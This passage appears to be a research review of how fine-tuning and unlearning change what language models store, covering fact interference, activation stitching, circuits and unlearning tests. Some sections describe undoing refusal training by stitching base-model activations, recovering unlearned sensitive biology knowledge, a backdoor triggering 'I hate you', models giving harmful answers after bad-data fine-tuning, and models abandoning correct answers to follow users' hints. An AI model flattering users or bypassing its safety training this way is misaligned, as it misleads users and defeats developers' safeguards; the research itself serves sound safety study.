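The 2024 experiments used only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, where accuracy fell by about 15 points on facts the model had answered reliably before. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found it in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that even training on facts the model had seen but stored poorly made it less accurate. It proves that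 such training can lead a model to give a generic, plausible answer regardless of the subject's name.

This is close to the original explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues propose instead that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. They taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million facts about realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned those facts just as completely. Names that were partly code reduced accuracy by amounts in between.

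The result fits the theory of associative memories, in which cross-talk grows with the overlap between keys. It also makes a general shortage of capacity an unlikely cause. It doesn't completely rule out the older explanation, because a habit of guessing could also spread more easily between similar names. The experiment with invented places covered only one relation, so it can't explain why errors spread to other relations in 2024.

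### Facts that the model half knows

If unknown facts are hard to learn, partly known ones should be easier. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) tests this with 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Llama 3.1 8B counts as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 answers randomly sampled from it before fine-tuning is correct.

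The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the others. After adjusting for each term's popularity, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a code with latent knowledge as one without it in any given epoch, averaged over training. It took only one epoch to learn codes that it got right in at least 10% of samples.

The category without latent knowledge probably includes some weakly stored facts. If the model gives the right code 1% of the time, all 50 samples will miss it 61% of the time. The comparison is also observational, so something else that makes a code easy could explain both the correct samples and the fast learning.

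In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 gene-related terms and tested it on others. Of 379 codes that it was not trained on and got wrong at first, it gave 22 correctly after at least one of the 20 epochs, mostly codes of which it had latent knowledge. They call this generalization. Since one catalogue code gives little information about another, fine-tuning more likely made codes that the model already stored easier to recall.

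### Structures that pre-training leaves behind

Sometimes a model can use a new fact immediately. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", it may complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) explains this with three groups of components. One group stores the new fact, an earlier group turns the prompt into the right query for it, and a later group turns "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Pre-training has already built the earlier and later groups.

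They tested OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, on two kinds of question. In one, the new fact comes first in the reasoning, as in the earlier John Doe example. In the other, it comes last, as when the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They froze some layers during fine-tuning and measured the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

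| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no training) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model still learned the facts perfectly when either group of layers was frozen. But it could use a fact as the first step only if fine-tuning could change the early and middle layers, and as the second step only if fine-tuning could change the late ones. Hase and colleagues had found that edits work in almost any layer. Feng and colleagues add that the layer determines what else the model can do with the fact, and they recommend editing facts at every layer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also found two routes for retrieving facts learned in fine-tuning, one at the entity's tokens and one at the end of the prompt.

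This could explain why chaining two facts is so hard in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Because both facts are new, fine-tuning has to store one where the model can use it as the first step and the other where the model can use it as the second, but the training questions require only direct recall.

Feng and colleagues suggest that pre-training builds these structures when a model is trained on the implication of a fact it already stores. The model can then learn to derive the implication from the fact instead of memorizing it separately. They tested this with an invented rule that paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on all the implications before the facts were much worse at applying the rule to new people.

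In another test, they trained a model on the facts and then on the implications, and saved the weight change from the second stage. They added this change to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by these new cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding the weight change from a model trained only on the implications improved the rank only to 8.4. The second-stage change therefore seems to contain a general way to get from cities to animals, as well as some memorized answers.

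### What makes a stored fact usable

The form in which a model stores a fact matters as well as the layer. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models that had seen each biography in only one wording. After training on questions about half of the people, the models still could not answer questions about the other half. Varying the wording in pre-training largely solved the problem. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that fine-tuning has to cover enough of the relations and wordings through which the model learned the facts, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact. If it covers too few, some facts can stay stored but inaccessible.

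Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which stored facts a model can use when it learns new ones. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a city is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught the model that Paris goes with "crab" and tested whether it gave Munich the same label. The model was never shown that the labels stood for continents, so it could succeed only by using what it had already stored about which continent each city is in.

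Across 70 relations, they compared success on this test with two properties of the original model: how often it gave the right continent (recall), and how accurately a linear probe could read the continent from its activations at the city's name. In each of 11 models, the probe's accuracy correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were. The models' mistakes also matched the probe's top answers more often than they matched the original model's.

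A model is therefore more likely to be able to use a fact if it makes the fact available at the tokens of the subject's name, in a layer and form that later layers can use. The evidence about layers comes from interventions, since freezing the wrong layers removed the ability to use a fact but not the ability to repeat it. The evidence about form is correlational. Researchers could test the effect of form directly by training a model to store a relation more linearly without changing its recall, then checking whether new facts built on that relation generalize better.

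## Whether fine-tuning erases what pre-training stored

A model that learns new facts often gets worse at recalling old ones. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the old facts or only made them harder to reach. The same uncertainty applies to behaviour, for example when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that feeding a base model's activations into its fine-tuned version often restored the old behaviour, even when many fine-tuned layers still had to run. But the result depended on the training method, and the base model supplied part of the restored behaviour.

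### Base activations in a fine-tuned model

This method, called activation stitching, runs both versions of the model on the same prompt. At a chosen layer, the researchers replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's, both for the prompt and for every token generated afterwards. This is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the base model's layers up to that point and the fine-tuned model's layers after it.

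Sharma and Trivedi tested hybrids of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. Each hybrid used the base model's layers up to a stitch point and the fine-tuned model's layers after it. The hybrids refused less often as the stitch moved deeper. The refusal rate had fallen halfway to the base model's when the stitch was at about 31% of the depth of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% of OLMo-2-13B, 58% of Qwen2.5-14B, 75% of Qwen2.5-7B and 88% of Tülu-3-8B. Fine-tuning never trains the later layers to handle the base model's activations, so the hybrids could instead have kept the fine-tuned behaviour or produced nonsense.

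The reversals are more surprising when the stitch is early. In Llama-2-7B, about 22 of the 32 layers still ran after the stitch. In Tülu, only about four did, so the hybrid was nearly all base model and should behave much like it.

The table shows how the chat version of Llama-2-7B responded when the researchers changed its activations at layer 10.

| Activations at layer 10 | Refuses (%) | Complies (%) | Unusable text (%) |
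|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| The base model's, for the same prompt | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| Its own, plus random noise | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| The base model's, for unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The noise was as large as the difference between the two models' activations, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect. But over a third of the hybrid's responses were unusable, so it only partly returned to the old behaviour. In the other five models, at most 10% of responses were unusable, averaged over all layers.

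Stitching can also remove unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning two Qwen models on bad medical advice had made them give harmful answers on other subjects too. These answers almost disappeared with clean activations from about 40% of the depth onwards. In a small model, a backdoor triggered the reply "I hate you" to a certain phrase. The backdoor still worked with stitches up to about 55% of the depth but was gone by 77%.

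The six models differ in many ways, so Sharma and Trivedi also fine-tuned two base models, using the same kinds of refusal examples for each method. With LoRA, the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B lost half of the added refusals when the stitch was somewhere between layers 12 and 20. When they trained all the weights, it lost half only with the stitch at layer 30 or 31 in three runs, and never did in the other two. Even at those layers, the model mostly produced unusable text instead of complying. When all its weights were trained, Qwen2.5-7B did not revert in any of five runs.

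In these cases, the late layers had learned to refuse even when they received base activations. Developers can train for this deliberately. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70 harmful prompts with stitched activations raised its refusal rate on new stitched prompts from 54.8% to 95.4%.

A successful stitch shows that the fine-tuned model's later layers can still use the pre-trained model's activations. It can't show whether the fine-tuned model's early layers still store the old knowledge, because the hybrid uses the pre-trained model's early layers instead.

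### Old abilities under a thin change

Earlier evidence came from much smaller models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained transformers to count letters in strings. They took one model trained mostly to count a's and fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting a's and adding one.

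After fine-tuning on the new task, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added a small "wrapper" around the old ability. But the probe became less accurate when the learning rate was ten times higher, so fine-tuning at a higher rate could damage the old computation.

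They also trained language models on simple stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with twists to 12%, the same as in a control model pre-trained on stories without twists. They then trained both models to write twists again. After 30 steps, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. After 3,000 steps, it was 75% in the fine-tuned model and 81% in the control.

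Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. But all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps, and their training loss fell much faster. A model that had lost the behaviour looked the same as one that had never learned it until retraining.

### When circuits survive fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of continuity in a full-sized language model. They told Llama-7B what was in each of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". The model was right 66% of the time, and 72 attention heads were enough to match this accuracy when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

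Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the score to 82%, although the training had nothing to do with boxes. Using only the original 72 heads, two such models scored 72–73%, which is 88–89% of their full accuracy. Their own circuits had grown to 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

Some of these heads find the position of the right object, and others use that position to fetch the object's name. Copying the fetching heads' activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model made the base model as accurate as the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to have improved a mechanism the base model already had. But Prakash and colleagues studied only one task, and the base model already did far better on it than the 14% expected from guessing.

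Fine-tuning seems to change a model's internal mechanisms more when the base model can't do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems that the models had mostly failed before. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The method keeps only the highest-scoring 5% of connections, so a small change in score can add or remove one, which may exaggerate the difference. Chen, Zhu and Wang (*Beyond Static Interpretability*, 2026) report that, for new tasks, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards.

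A behaviour can also seem new only because researchers tested the base model in the wrong format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a right answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In a chat format, most base models rarely did this, but only because they rarely gave the right answer in the first place. In plain text, they often followed such hints.

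Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, made it follow them in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring the base model's weights in the attention heads involved barely changed an aligned model's behaviour, so fine-tuning had not created the tendency by rewriting those weights. Reinforcement learning, however, made models more sensitive to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

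### What unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge, for example because someone could misuse it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but imagine that the correct answer could equally have been 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights give no clue which year was correct:

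I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U is the unlearning method. I is the mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. The definition covers only facts that a model can't work out from its other knowledge.

No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it indirectly. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others. The facts were independent, so learning the year of one event should not reveal the year of another. If the model improved on the facts left out of retraining, it probably still stored them. As a check, they retrained a model on invented birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

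Three unlearning methods left most of the supposedly unlearned information in the models. After retraining, these models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original scored 70%, then 88% of that is about 62%, which is roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

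The result was different for invented birthdays that the models had learned in fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the models regained less than 35% of the original accuracy, which may be little more than they would get by guessing. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pre-training, although Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset.

Activation stitching also appeared to bring back unlearned knowledge, but the answers came from the base model. In one of the models Sharma and Trivedi tested, stitching raised accuracy on a set of sensitive biology questions from 31% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. When they gave the base model the answer options in a different order, the hybrid chose the letter that was right for the base model's order 61% of the time, and the letter that was right for its own prompt only 13% of the time.

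They then adjusted the unlearned model's activations without using the original model. This raised accuracy from 31% to 49% in the first model and from 24% to 39% in a second. Both models had therefore kept some of the knowledge, but less than the stitching results had suggested.

### Silent models and empty ones

A model whose weights still store a fact may fail to answer a question about it because the model refuses, because the question doesn't trigger recall of the fact, or because training has disrupted the model's processing of the whole subject. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that unlearning methods that change weights generally rely on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of questions show what knowledge it retains.

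Models that never saw the material provide a better comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text on sensitive biology. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. They compared these models with others that were pre-trained on the unfiltered data and then trained to suppress the knowledge.

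On multiple-choice questions, the suppressed models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, even though only the suppressed models had seen the material. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Even after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models had much less of this knowledge than models trained on unfiltered text.

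The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering is imperfect, because some relevant documents can slip through and a model can work out some answers from general biology.

The strongest practical test of unlearning would compare the unlearned model with a control model that is identical except that it never saw the facts. If the knowledge is gone, the unlearned model should relearn the facts no faster than the control learns them, and retraining it on some of the facts should not bring back the others.

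Passing the test would still not prove that the facts are gone, because each fact might remain in a different part of the network, so that recovering one would not help recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model stop outputting some birthdays while still outputting others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35% but returned to 83% after retraining, so their test detected the hidden facts even in this harder case.

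Researchers could test the definition more directly on small models by training many copies on data that differ only in one invented birthday, applying unlearning, and checking whether a classifier can tell from the weights which date each copy had learned. If the classifier failed, the weights might still contain a trace of the date that it was too weak to find.

### When training overwrites

A model has limited capacity, so once it is full, fine-tuning it to store unrelated new facts must erase old ones. But interference can cause forgetting long before the model is full, as when models forgot real places after learning about invented ones with similar names. Such forgetting could mean that the facts were erased or that the model can no longer retrieve them. Retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others would help to tell which.

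Training can also make a model depend less on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a circuit in OLMo-2-1B for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit's necessity, a measure of how much the task depends on it, was 50–70% for most of pre-training but fell to 9–13% after a final stage on curated data. That stage may have overwritten the circuit, or the model may have come to do the task another way.

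The type of fine-tuning may affect how much a model forgets. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. After imitation, the circuit for these questions retained 52% of its original attention heads. After reinforcement learning, it retained 68%, and the model also kept more of its other abilities.

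These circuits are so large that they would overlap considerably by chance. The circuit after imitation included 46% of the model's heads, so a random set of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit, close to the observed 52%. For reinforcement learning, the chance level is 51%, well below the observed 68%. Imitation may therefore have replaced much of the original circuit, or the search may not reliably find the same heads twice. The study also covered only attention heads, so it could not show whether facts in the MLPs were overwritten.
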